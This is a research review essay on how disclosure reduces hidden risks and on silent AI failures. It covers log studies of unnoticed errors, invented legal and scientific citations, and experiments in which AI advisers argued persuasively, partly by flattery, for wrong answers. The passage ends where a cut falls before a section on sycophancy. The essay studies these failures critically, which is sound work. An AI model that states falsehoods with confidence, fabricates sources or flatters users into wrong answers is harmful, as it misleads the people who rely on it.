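An imperfect test can still greatly reduce people's exposure to arsenic. In *Well-Switching to Reduce Arsenic Exposure in Bangladesh*, Jameel, Mozumder and colleagues (2021) simulated what would happen if everyone with a red pump in part of Araihazar moved to a green one within 100 metres. Average exposure would fall from 134 to 37 µg/L if the colours were perfectly accurate. It would fall to 41 µg/L if the colours were based on field kits, although 4% of people would end up drinking more arsenic than before.

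Reducing the result to two colours raised exposure more than the kits' errors did. The kits sort water into nine bands, and if families could see the band instead of a colour, average exposure would fall to 24 µg/L. A family whose water contained 600 µg/L could then move to a well with 60, even though both pumps would be red. Many families don't switch wells, so all of these figures are too optimistic, but comparing them still shows that a rough reading on a fine scale protects people better than an accurate reading reduced to "safe" or "unsafe".

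Labels also need upkeep. When George and colleagues surveyed 6,646 households in the Singair subdistrict in 2009 and 2010, 95% of the tested wells no longer had a visible label. Families had also kept installing wells, and about 90% of those installed in the previous year were untested. When the researchers asked people with untested wells, fewer than 13% knew of a safe source nearby. The new wells had made the campaign's results out of date, much as an update to an AI assistant makes earlier tests of it out of date.

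Charging for tests would probably leave many of these wells untested. In the 2023 trial, 79% of households said they would pay about $1.60 for a test, but in earlier studies only 25–30% bought one at about $0.60.

### Reports that changed the supplier

Since 1999, most American water companies have had to issue an annual report listing any violations of drinking-water standards, even though their customers usually have no other supplier. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that having to mail the report to every customer led the larger systems to reduce their violations by 30–44%, and their more severe health violations by 40–57%.

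Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the work to 46,900 systems across the country. A system with up to 500 customers only has to provide its report on request, a larger one has to publish it, for example in a local newspaper, and one with at least 10,000 has to mail it. At each size limit, Baker and colleagues matched systems above it with similar ones below it and compared how their violations changed from 1998, the first year the reports covered. Having to publish a report reduced health-related violations by about 33%, and the effect lasted until the data ended in 2001. The evidence that mailing reduced them further was mixed.

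Customer pressure probably did not cause the improvement. Baker and colleagues found no consistent sign that mailing a report to every customer had a clear benefit, or that the effect was larger in richer or more politically liberal counties, as one might expect if angry customers had forced the change. Customers also had little financial power. Drinking water is only about 3% of household water use, so a company would lose little revenue if they all switched to bottled water. The researchers think operators most likely learned from compiling the reports and improved their procedures, but the study had no data on what operators did.

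The result has two weaknesses. When Baker and colleagues left out systems with more than 10,000 customers, the effect disappeared in one version of their analysis. They also measured recorded violations, which a company can reduce by choosing when and where it takes samples. Bennear had found water systems doing this in earlier research. But if the operators did learn from their own figures, requiring an AI developer to count and publish its systems' errors might also lead it to reduce them, even if hardly any users read the report.

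### Restaurant grades and the salmonella outbreak

In January 1998, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants to display. Five years later, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen, that diners had responded to the grades, and that hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by 20% compared with the rest of California. Scholars treated the grades as a model of good disclosure, and nearly 30 cities, regions and countries later adopted similar schemes.

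Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected more years of data and concluded that the fall in illness had another cause. In the mid-1990s, southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, and investigators traced much of it to a single egg ranch. Cases were already falling before grading began. In 1998 the salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of southern California as if it had introduced grades that year, they found an apparent effect of about the same size.

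Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that illness in Los Angeles still fell significantly compared with central and northern California. They accepted that it did not fall significantly compared with the rest of southern California, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. That is possible if, say, restaurant chains raised their standards across the region. But it cannot explain why salmonella began to fall around 1995, and it would be odd for the grades to help Orange County more than Los Angeles. The outbreak is a simpler explanation, so there is no good evidence that the grades made people healthier.

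Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings, so diners may well have paid attention to the grades. Later evidence suggests that how grades reach diners matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that when the review site Yelp posted San Francisco's hygiene scores, the study's measure of intention to buy fell by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to higher-scoring ones. An alert shown only for the worst restaurants reduced this measure by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to get a second.

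Higher scores are weaker evidence of cleaner kitchens when inspectors grade leniently or inconsistently. According to the Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure laws, Ho's earlier research found grade inflation in San Diego and significant inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. An inspector who knows that a low grade will drive customers away has a reason to be lenient, and diners cannot tell whether a restaurant deserved its A.

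### Radon at the sale of a house

A house sale is a good time to deal with radon because the buyer has a deadline and can ask the seller to pay. Many American states require sellers to disclose what they know about radon in the house. *Short-Term vs. Long-Term*, a review of radon measurement, lists 29 such states, while *State Radon Laws* (2017) lists 37, perhaps because the two define disclosure differently.

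Minnesota strengthened its requirements in January 2014. Sellers must now give buyers specific information about radon before they sign, although the Minnesota Department of Health only recommends a test. In *New disclosure law helps to increase number of homes fixed* (2014), the department reported that the number of homes fixed had doubled in the law's first year and that most of the additional repairs took place during sales. By 2015 the annual number was more than 300% above its level before 2012, according to AARST's *Homebuyer Awareness Notification Law Toolkit* (2024). AARST, a trade association for radon professionals, partly credits the state's outreach and public debate about the law. Neither source compares Minnesota with a similar state without such a law, so the law's share of the increase is unknown. Still, if the law worked, one would expect most of the additional repairs to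 take place during sales, as they did.

Requiring sellers to disclose test results without requiring a test can discourage testing, because an owner who never tests has nothing to disclose. In California, radon tests are mostly voluntary but sellers have to disclose the results, according to the California Department of Public Health's *Radon and Real Estate*. A law on reporting AI incidents would give companies the same incentive not to look for failures if it covered only the ones they already knew about. Montgomery County, Maryland, avoided the problem in 2015, when it became the first place in the country to require a radon test for homes on sale, according to the American Lung Association's *Radon Testing and Home Sales* (2021).

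### When disclosure helps and when it misleads

Disclosure led people to safer choices most clearly when it concerned their own well or house and they could act on it easily. In Araihazar, villagers' pumps were labelled, there was often a safer one a short walk away, and staff came back to answer questions. Customers of American water companies had no such choice, and disclosure seems to have helped them only because the companies changed their behaviour. In both cases, someone had to test the water whether or not the well's owner or the water company wanted to know the result.

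Even an accurate test result can mislead if people take it to cover more than the test did. *Research to Move Toward Evidence-Based Recommendations for Lead Service Line Disclosure Policies* describes surveys about homes connected to the water main by a lead pipe. Some respondents imagined renting such a home from a landlord who disclosed the pipe and showed them a water test result below the official action level for lead. They saw less risk and were less willing to do anything about the pipe than respondents told only about it. The researchers therefore advised against combining the two disclosures.

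The renters' reaction was partly reasonable, since a low reading is evidence about the water on the day of the test. But lead levels can change from one sample to the next, and the pipe is still in the ground. Withholding the reading would deprive renters of accurate information. It might be better to state beside the result what the test cannot rule out and when to repeat it. An AI company that publishes a good test score could do the same by naming the tasks and the version of the system it tested.

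## How often AI fails without a visible sign

Testers in Bangladesh could count contaminated wells with a field kit that measured arsenic, but no such kit exists for AI conversations. To estimate how often AI fails silently, researchers have used conversation logs, the wording of answers and records of failures discovered later. Each source is incomplete in a different way.

### Conversations without complaints

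In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) studied 100,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT that took place between April 2023 and May 2024. Users got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations with identifying details removed.

Checking even one conversation could take a lot of research, so Potts and Sudhof had AI models do the labelling. First, three newer models marked the turns of each conversation for 63 signals. Fifty concerned the assistant, such as a factual error, and 13 concerned the user, such as correcting the assistant or expressing frustration. Then one of the three, Claude Opus 4.6, used only a summary of these marks, including where the models had disagreed, to decide whether the conversation had failed and whether the user had reacted.

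By this method, 62,557 conversations contained a failure. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of them, reacted in 12%, and reacted to one failure but not another in the remaining 9%. A company that looked only for complaints would therefore notice about a fifth of these conversations.

The most common failure was what Potts and Sudhof call the walkaway, in which the conversation stops before the user has got what she needed. In the silent mismatch, the assistant gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask. A homeowner might want to know how to appeal a tax bill and get an explanation of how to pay it in instalments. In the confidence trap, the assistant states something false with complete certainty, often with specific details and real-sounding sources, and the user accepts it. Of all the types, this is the closest to a silent error. Less often, the assistant drifted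 off the subject, contradicted itself or kept repeating an answer the user had already corrected.

Failures that users reacted to were most strongly associated with software development. Programmers are often experts, and when code doesn't run, they can tell within minutes that it is wrong.

The labels are less certain than the large sample suggests. When a second model, GPT-5.4, labelled 10,000 of the conversations, it agreed with Opus 94% of the time on whether and how each conversation had failed. But both models read the same summary of each conversation, so they could agree and both be wrong. When the models read the conversations themselves, they agreed 86% of the time. In the first stage, they agreed less about whether the assistant had made a factual error than about whether the user had corrected it. Potts and Sudhof read some conversations to define the types of failure, but they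 don't report comparing the final labels with labels made by people.

### What silent users may have noticed

Potts and Sudhof call a failure invisible if the user gives no sign of it, whether or not she noticed it. A homeowner who sees that the AI gave the wrong tax deadline, closes the chat and phones the tax office looks the same in the log as one who believes the AI and misses the deadline.

In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message. Users could react to an answer only by sending another message, so almost any failure in these conversations would count as invisible. In conversations with more than one user message, only 50% of failures were invisible. These figures imply that about 36,000 of the 49,368 invisible failures, almost three quarters, came from conversations with a single user message.

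Some of the silent users in the logs had surely noticed the failure. *Feedback by Design* (2026) reports interviews with 16 users of AI assistants, who described repeating a request, restarting the conversation or trying another company's model when something went wrong. Inexperienced users often gave up, and several said they hadn't known they could give feedback. Other silent users may have been happy with an answer that the annotating models judged inadequate.

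Asking users about failures picks up some that they noticed but did not mention in the conversation. *MonitrLLM* (2026) collected 194 conversations along with the users' own ratings and notes, and found a failure in 45 of them (23.1%). Users rated these conversations 1.52 points lower on average than the rest. But some users caught only part of an error, and users could not report errors they missed entirely, so the true failure rate is probably higher than 23.1%.

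The 79% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of failed conversations in which the user noticed nothing. Whether the user noticed matters less to the company that runs the assistant, because it learns nothing from a user who leaves without saying anything.

### Newer models on old requests

ChatGPT has improved a lot since 2024, so Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 of the one-message conversations and had four newer models (GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6) answer the same requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%. The vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because the people who wrote the requests never saw the new answers.

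The fall in the failure rate is more informative, although its size is uncertain. Opus was judging new answers from itself and similarly capable models. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that it could reliably detect failures in the old answers because it was much more capable than the models that wrote them, and it may overlook mistakes that it would make itself. The starting figure of 41.7% is also hard to reconcile with the main sample, where the reported numbers imply that about 57% of one-message conversations failed. And people now ask AI for things that few would have tried in 2023, so a test on old requests probably understates how often the new models fail on current ones.

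Some habits that lead to silent mismatches became less common but did not disappear. Sonnet 4.6 went ahead without asking for clarification in 21.7% of its answers, compared with 39.5% for the older models. The models that annotated the answers often disagreed about when this had happened.

### Whether the wording gives an error away

Researchers cannot tell from logs whether silent users could have noticed the errors. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) approached this question in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* by looking for clues in the answers. They tested the language model that Apple builds into its devices and makes available to other companies' apps. The model has roughly three billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so it is small enough to run on the device.

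Pandey and colleagues collected 3,019 short answers for which the model stated a confidence of 80% or more. Only 858 were right. For each answer they measured 15 features that a user could see, including length, readability, hedging, specificity and stated confidence. They then trained a classifier to separate right answers from wrong ones using only these features.

The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.55, which means that if one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, it would rank the right one higher about 55% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect classifier 1. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged almost 99 out of 100 and was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. Three other small models had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.64, so Apple's was not unusual.

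The result, which Pandey and colleagues describe as equivalent to chance, was slightly better than chance but reliably below 0.60, the lowest score they considered useful. Their grading may have made the two groups look more alike than they were. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected wording after minor tidying, so they may have marked some right answers wrong.

No users took part in this study, and the 15 features describe an answer's style rather than its meaning. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia will catch an answer that names Sydney, however well written it is. But the result suggests that people who don't know the subject can't protect themselves by reading closely for signs of doubt, since even a classifier trained on thousands of graded answers could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones by style. Experiments on reliance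 are needed to measure how many errors real users would catch and how often they would act on the ones they missed.

Some errors that readers overlook leave traces in the text. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 references that ten language models produced on request. A classifier given only the text of each reference distinguished invented ones from real ones with an AUROC of 0.876. The main clue was that invented references listed fewer authors, which a person reading a single reference would have no reason to find odd. Software could therefore flag many errors that people can't perceive, at least where the output has a regular format.

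### Asking the same question five times

A user can also compare several answers to the same question. A model that has learned a fact tends to give the same answer each time, but made-up details often change. Pandey and colleagues used this to build a check that asked Apple's model each question five times and withheld the answer if the replies differed too much.

They first tried the check on questions with a false premise, such as a question about something that doesn't exist. Without it, the model confidently made up an answer to 57 of 76 such questions, or 75%. With it, the number fell to two, or 2.6%. But withholding an answer is always correct on these questions, so a program that never answered anything would have scored even better. The results for ordinary factual questions give a better idea of the cost. The reported percentages work out as follows:

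| Result for 103 factual questions | Single answer | Five answers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 44 | 24 |
| Wrong | 59 | 5 |
| Withheld | 0 | 74 |

The check removed most of the errors and raised the share of given answers that were right from 43% to 83%. But it also removed about 20 right answers and left 72% of the user's questions unanswered. That trade-off is probably worthwhile for the dose of a medicine but not for a pub quiz. The check also uses up to five times as much computing, which drains a phone's battery.

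Comparing a model's answers to the same question doesn't reveal a mistake it makes every time. Users can compare answers from different models instead. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, only 16.5% of all references were accurate, but 95.6% of those that at least three models produced were accurate.

These rates probably do not apply to the much larger frontier models that most people use through ChatGPT or Claude. Apple's three-billion-parameter model can store far fewer facts, and the app cannot fall back on a stronger model when it fails. Pandey and colleagues also required most answers in a fixed format, which suppresses the written reasoning that larger models often produce. In their earlier work on larger models, the balance of hedging and checking in that reasoning helped identify errors, but it added nothing on Apple's model. A frontier model may therefore make fewer errors, and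 those errors may be easier to detect. But it could also make its remaining errors consistently, which would make asking five times less helpful, and tests of a small model can't show whether it does.

### Incidents that people reported

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm, or near harm, involving AI. Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to classify 1,339 incidents from their titles and descriptions, and counted an incident as over-reliance only when all three models classified it that way. They found 147, or 11%. The count covers any kind of AI, not just chatbots, but excludes scams in which a criminal used AI to deceive someone.

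One of the researchers then labelled 100 incidents without seeing the models' votes. The researcher agreed with about 70% of the models' over-reliance labels, and the models had flagged about 70% of the incidents that the researcher labelled as over-reliance. The models probably missed a larger share across the whole database, because the sample deliberately included many incidents they had flagged. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend using the count only to describe broad trends.

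The AI Incident Database has grown since. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 additions between May and July 2026, and by late 2026 the database's front page showed incident number 1697. In that incident, a former police officer reportedly used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. The total therefore includes more than AI errors, and it does not show how many of those errors were silent.

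People submit these reports voluntarily, and MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, which rates the severity of the harm in each incident, warns that the database is bound to have some sampling bias. This bias leads to an undercount of silent errors, because someone has to discover the error, connect it to AI and think it worth reporting. A user who gets a wrong tax date from an AI and pays a $50 penalty will probably blame herself or the tax office.

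### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have more reason than most people to check each other's work, so errors that would go unnoticed elsewhere show up in court records. In 2023, two lawyers in a New York lawsuit against the airline Avianca filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

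In *AI Hallucination Cases*, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The list grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025), and to 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

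New cases seem to have become less frequent during 2026. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models, which is plausible, but some of the fall may disappear as he finds more cases. Subtracting the 2026 figures from the total leaves 944 earlier cases, but the list had only 690 in mid-December 2025. He probably added many of the other 254 well after the courts had decided them, and the figures for the latest quarters may grow in the same way.

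The errors may also be getting harder to find. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a US federal appeals court, wrote in February that the problem showed no sign of abating. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the court's observation that it now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of the law. A reader can catch an invented case by looking it up, but has to read the case to catch a misstatement. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) also includes arguments that quietly hurt the client among AI's legal mistakes. The opposing lawyer has a reason to expose an invented case, but not to point out a bad argument that helps her side.

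Even the cases that courts have dealt with are hard to count. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Charlotin listed 1,058 in the United States, while the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw had put warnings on 889 and 797 decisions, respectively. About 60% of Charlotin's American cases involved people representing themselves and 40% involved lawyers. Lee (2026) reports in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* that a British tracker, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October.

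These records all omit fabricated material that nobody caught. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but his list can't show it, because nobody knows how many filings contained fabrications that neither the judge nor the other side checked.

### References that nobody had to catch

Researchers can avoid this problem by checking every output of one kind, whether or not anyone has complained. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for 111 million scientific references from 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in large indexes of academic work and, if that failed, in Google Scholar.

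Some references had always failed such a search because of misprints or obscure sources. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured how often this happened before ChatGPT's release and attributed only the later increase to AI. By August 2025, the increase was 0.2% to 0.4% of references in three of the four collections of papers they studied, and 1.9% in the fourth, which covers social science and law. If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. The increase was larger in fields whose papers showed more signs of AI writing, which supports attributing it to AI.

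Most of the growth in invented references came from papers that had a few of them among many real ones, so a reader who checked two or three references would usually find nothing wrong.

This audit also estimated how many errors escaped detection. At one large site where scientists post papers before peer review, about 79% of the invented references got past the moderators, although checking references is not their main job. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 biology papers with untraceable references from a similar site to publication in journals, and about 85% of the invented references were still in the published versions. Searching for the title exposes most invented references within a minute. They survived because they look real, and authors, referees and editors seldom look up a reference that seems normal.

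The method detects only citations to works that do not exist. It misses real papers cited for claims they do not contain, an error that Zhao and colleagues believe is more common.

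## Experiments on reliance when AI errors are silent

Researchers can use logs and audits to count the AI errors that people failed to catch, but not to determine how many of those errors people believed and acted on. In an experiment, researchers choose which answers will be wrong and record which participants follow them.

### Older machines that failed quietly

Psychologists studied silent failures long before AI assistants existed. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people use a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system watched for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The system's reliability stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants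 whose system had constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching what it missed, an effect the researchers called complacency. The effect disappeared when watching for malfunctions was the only task, so people's other work was part of the cause.

The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground two years later. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), explains how. About an hour after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its satellite navigation (GPS) antenna came loose. The receiver began to estimate the ship's position from its speed and heading, without accounting for wind and current. It chirped for one second, about as loudly as a wristwatch, and then showed the small letters "SOL" and "DR" on its display. Nobody had connected the receiver to an external alarm. The crew noticed nothing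 for more than 34 hours, rather than the 24 that Lee and See give, and the ship hit a shoal near Nantucket, 17 miles from where the officers thought they were. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million.

The officers plotted the ship's position on a chart every hour, but they took it from the faulty GPS receiver. They also relied on an alarm that would sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS had failed, both estimates used the same speed and heading data, so they always agreed. The ship carried a second, independent radio receiver that would have exposed the error. The NTSB suggested that after three and a half years of reliable GPS, the officers may have thought they no longer needed to check it against the second receiver.

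Later work on driving has changed the explanation for why people fail to respond to silent errors. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020), Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues made a simulated car drift off its line without any alert. Drivers left the road in only 0.25% of trials, although they reacted later when they also had to listen for target letters. But a steering fault occurred in every 15-second trial, so they had reason to expect one. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), drivers on a test track used automation that was highly reliable but not perfect. Despite reminders and explicit instructions about the system's limits, 21 of 76 drivers crashed into a car or a bag while looking at it. They had seen the danger but had not understood that they needed to act. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, experts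 become complacent too, and simple practice does not prevent it.

People could still see signs of these failures, such as a drifting car or two letters on a display, but a wrong answer from an AI assistant may come with none.

### Advice from a chatbot with a known record

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments in which they controlled how often an AI adviser was right. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball or an Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. The questions were so hard that participants in the first experiment got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

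Participants then discussed five of the questions with the adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was the language model GPT-4.5, instructed to argue as persuasively as possible for an answer the researchers had assigned. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's original answer, so the researchers could measure reliance by counting how many switched.

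In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 95% of them followed an adviser that had always been right, 80% followed one that had been right half the time, and 61% followed one that had always been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 students did the same without ever learning the correct answers. The figures were 90%, 88% and 89%, so students were about as likely to follow an adviser that had given four wrong answers in a row as one that had always been right.

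In both experiments, the fifth question was the one each participant had felt least sure about. From participants' confidence ratings, the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. A third experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion much harder. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers randomly decided who would receive feedback. For about half of the students, they also replaced the conversation with a single message that named an answer and gave no reasons.

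| Adviser's record on the first four questions | Conversation, feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

The table shows how many students switched from a right answer to the adviser's wrong one. With feedback, they followed a good adviser far more often than a bad one. Without it, they followed the bad adviser slightly more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

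Every percentage in the table counts people who made a mistake, but the 67% who followed an adviser with a perfect record had good reason to. It had been right on all four earlier questions, and on two of them it had corrected an answer they had felt sure of. From the feedback, they could learn how reliable the adviser usually was, but not that its fifth answer was wrong. Calibrated trust therefore doesn't prevent people from accepting a reliable system's occasional silent errors. They would have to check the particular answer to catch those.

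Conversations changed more minds than hints did (42% compared with 17%). Flattery was the adviser tactic most closely linked with success. But a good record made both hints and conversations more persuasive, so people may have learned how often the adviser was right without forming any attachment to it.

### Human advisers and first impressions

The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones, with GPT-5 replacing GPT-4.5 as the AI. Its 386 participants were American adults recruited online, with an average age of 37, and some of them served as the human advisers. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. Across the five questions, participants ended up with the answer their adviser had argued for 83% of the time when the adviser was an AI and 65% of the time when it was a person.

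This comparison measures the quality of the arguments at least as much as trust in machines. Nobody told participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Of those with an AI, 94% guessed correctly, but 53% of those with a human also thought they had an AI. The AI's messages were about four times as long as the humans'. The human advisers were strangers with no special knowledge, and they had to defend whichever answer the researchers assigned them. Even when that answer was right, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. An expert on the topic would presumably do better, so the experiment does not show that people prefer an AI's advice to an expert's.

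A good record made participants more likely to follow an AI adviser but had no significant effect for human advisers. On the fifth question, 90% of participants followed an AI that had always been right, and 55% followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person, or that the human advisers argued too poorly for a good record to make people follow them.

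The researchers concluded that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. When participants disagreed with the AI in their first conversation, they adopted its answer 83% of the time. After four correct answers, this rose to 90%, which was not a significant increase. However, the first conversations included more true claims than the fifth. When the researchers compared conversations with equal chances of a true claim, a good record raised the figure from 74% to 90%, which was barely significant.

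The third experiment fits less well with the claim that trust is only lost. When students were sure of their own answer, feedback raised reliance on the good adviser from 38% to 67% and lowered reliance on the bad one from 48% to 21%. The claim that trust starts high and is then lost therefore describes people who are unsure of the answer better than people who think they know it. Many of the students had also probably used AI assistants before, so the trust they showed in the first conversation could have come from that experience.

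### Reasoning with a missing step

Some AI systems show their reasoning, which might help users catch errors they would miss if they saw only the answer. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this with 800 online workers. Each saw a picture with a short description of a social situation, followed by an AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some participants saw sound reasoning. For the others, the researchers had removed an important step, introduced a contradiction or added an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system.

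| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

A careful reader can find a contradiction or an invented detail on the page, but to notice a missing step, the reader has to work out what should have been there. People similarly failed to notice the missing causes in Slovic's diagram of car faults. Participants who missed an error of any kind trusted the system almost as much as those who had seen sound reasoning.

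Park and colleagues give two sets of figures for how often people missed an error and still rated their agreement or trust at 5 or more. When they separate right verdicts from wrong ones, the rate is 35–42% for missing steps and 9–14% for contradictions and invented details. Their overall rates are 27.5% for missing steps, 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for invented details. The two sets cannot both be correct, because an overall rate has to lie between the rates for right and wrong verdicts. In both sets, though, people were about twice as likely or more to miss an error and still rely on the AI when the error was a missing step.

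People also judged the reasoning by its conclusion. When the reasoning was sound, 4% of participants reported an error if the verdict matched the one in the researchers' source, and 27% did if it was the opposite. Confident wording had a smaller effect, lowering the share who reported an error from 47% to 40.5%. It did not change participants' stated trust, so a survey about trust would not have detected the effect.

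The study probably overstates how many errors people would catch in everyday use, because participants were asked directly whether there was an error. But some readers may have filled in the missing step because it seemed too obvious to mention, and it would be unfair to count that as blind trust. Moral verdicts also have no agreed correct answer, so the results may not carry over to questions that do, such as when a tax return is due.

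Another AI could look for the missing step, but it would have to be told what to look for. When the researchers asked a model the same general question they had asked people, it found 31% of the omissions. When they told it to look for missing premises, it found 90%, but it also reported errors in half of the sound reasoning.

### Mistakes that people can see

People adjust their trust after an error they notice, though not always by the right amount. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, asked 364 people to imagine they were military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each watched an AI classify 14 images. Most groups saw it flag one harmless image, at the beginning, the end or a random point, while a control group saw no mistakes.

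Every AI that made a mistake was right 13 times out of 14, but participants' trust depended on when the mistake came and how serious it was. Considering severity makes sense because serious mistakes do more harm, but considering timing is harder to justify, since the AI was no less reliable when its one mistake came last. Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could influence trust just by ending a session with a success. Earlier experiments with robots produced conflicting results on whether early or late mistakes damage trust more, so there may be no general rule.

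A person who overlooks an error has the same experience as someone in the control group, who saw none. An assistant with a few obvious errors could therefore lose more trust than one with many hidden errors. Removing only the errors that users notice would make an assistant more reliable, but it could raise their trust by more than the improvement justifies.

### Who resists bad advice and who rejects good advice

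In conversations, over-reliance was much more common than under-reliance. Jones and colleagues pooled the first conversations from all four experiments and the last conversations from all but the third, counting only those in which the participant had disagreed with the AI. Participants switched to the AI's answer 71% of the time when it was wrong and rejected it 19% of the time when it was right.

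Hints produced the opposite mistake. On the first four questions of the third experiment, students who got no feedback switched to a correct hint only 25% of the time and otherwise kept their wrong answers. They had felt sure of those answers, and the hints gave no reason to change them. Their caution didn't protect them from bad hints, which they followed 32% of the time. An assistant that gives short answers without explanation might make its users less gullible but also leave them less well informed.

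Students who said they knew more about physics, logic or probability scored higher on those questions, but they were no harder to persuade to abandon a right answer. Confidence in the particular answer helped more. The researchers estimated that a person who was right and 50% confident had an 82% chance of giving in to the AI, compared with 60% for someone who was right and 90% confident. People who enjoy thinking hard were also somewhat more resistant. But strong confidence is a poor guide to when to resist, because 45% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. When an AI adviser defended a false answer to someone who disagreed, it abandoned the answer in only 11% of conversations, and GPT-5 never did.

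Students without feedback noticed some of the bad advice. On the first four questions of the second experiment, when they disagreed with the adviser, they adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. Afterwards, they rated the always-right adviser as making fewer errors. Yet on the fifth question they followed both advisers equally. They had rejected particular claims without concluding that the adviser was unreliable, perhaps because nobody had confirmed their suspicions.

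The theory's first prediction, that without feedback people's reliance on an AI would stop tracking its reliability, held in both experiments that tested it. The mechanism may differ from the one the theory describes, in which people gradually become less vigilant as they use the AI without noticing problems. In the second experiment, reliance was high from the start and showed no steady change from one conversation to the next.

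The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Nobody paid the students for correct answers, and the conversations in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average. An ordinary assistant does not pick a side and argue for it regardless of the truth, so its errors may be less persuasive than those in the experiments. But its users often have no answer of their own, so they may accept an error without being persuaded.

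The experiments also removed one way people might calibrate without feedback, which is to notice how often the assistant agrees with them on questions they can answer themselves. Suppose a user is right about 80% of two-option questions, and her errors are independent of the assistant's. If the assistant is right 95% of the time, they will agree on 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of questions. If it is right only 60% of the time, they will agree on 56%. Over 50 questions, that is about 38 agreements compared with 28, a large enough difference to make her suspicious.

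If a user is right only half the time, she and the assistant will agree on half of the questions however good or bad the assistant is. Jones and colleagues created this situation by choosing the first four questions so that each participant had already answered two correctly and two incorrectly. In earlier research they cite, people learned without feedback which human advisers were better, partly because they knew enough to recognise a good or an absurd guess. An AI user may be able to do the same in a subject she knows well, provided the assistant doesn't simply agree with whatever she says.

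## Experiments on sycophancy

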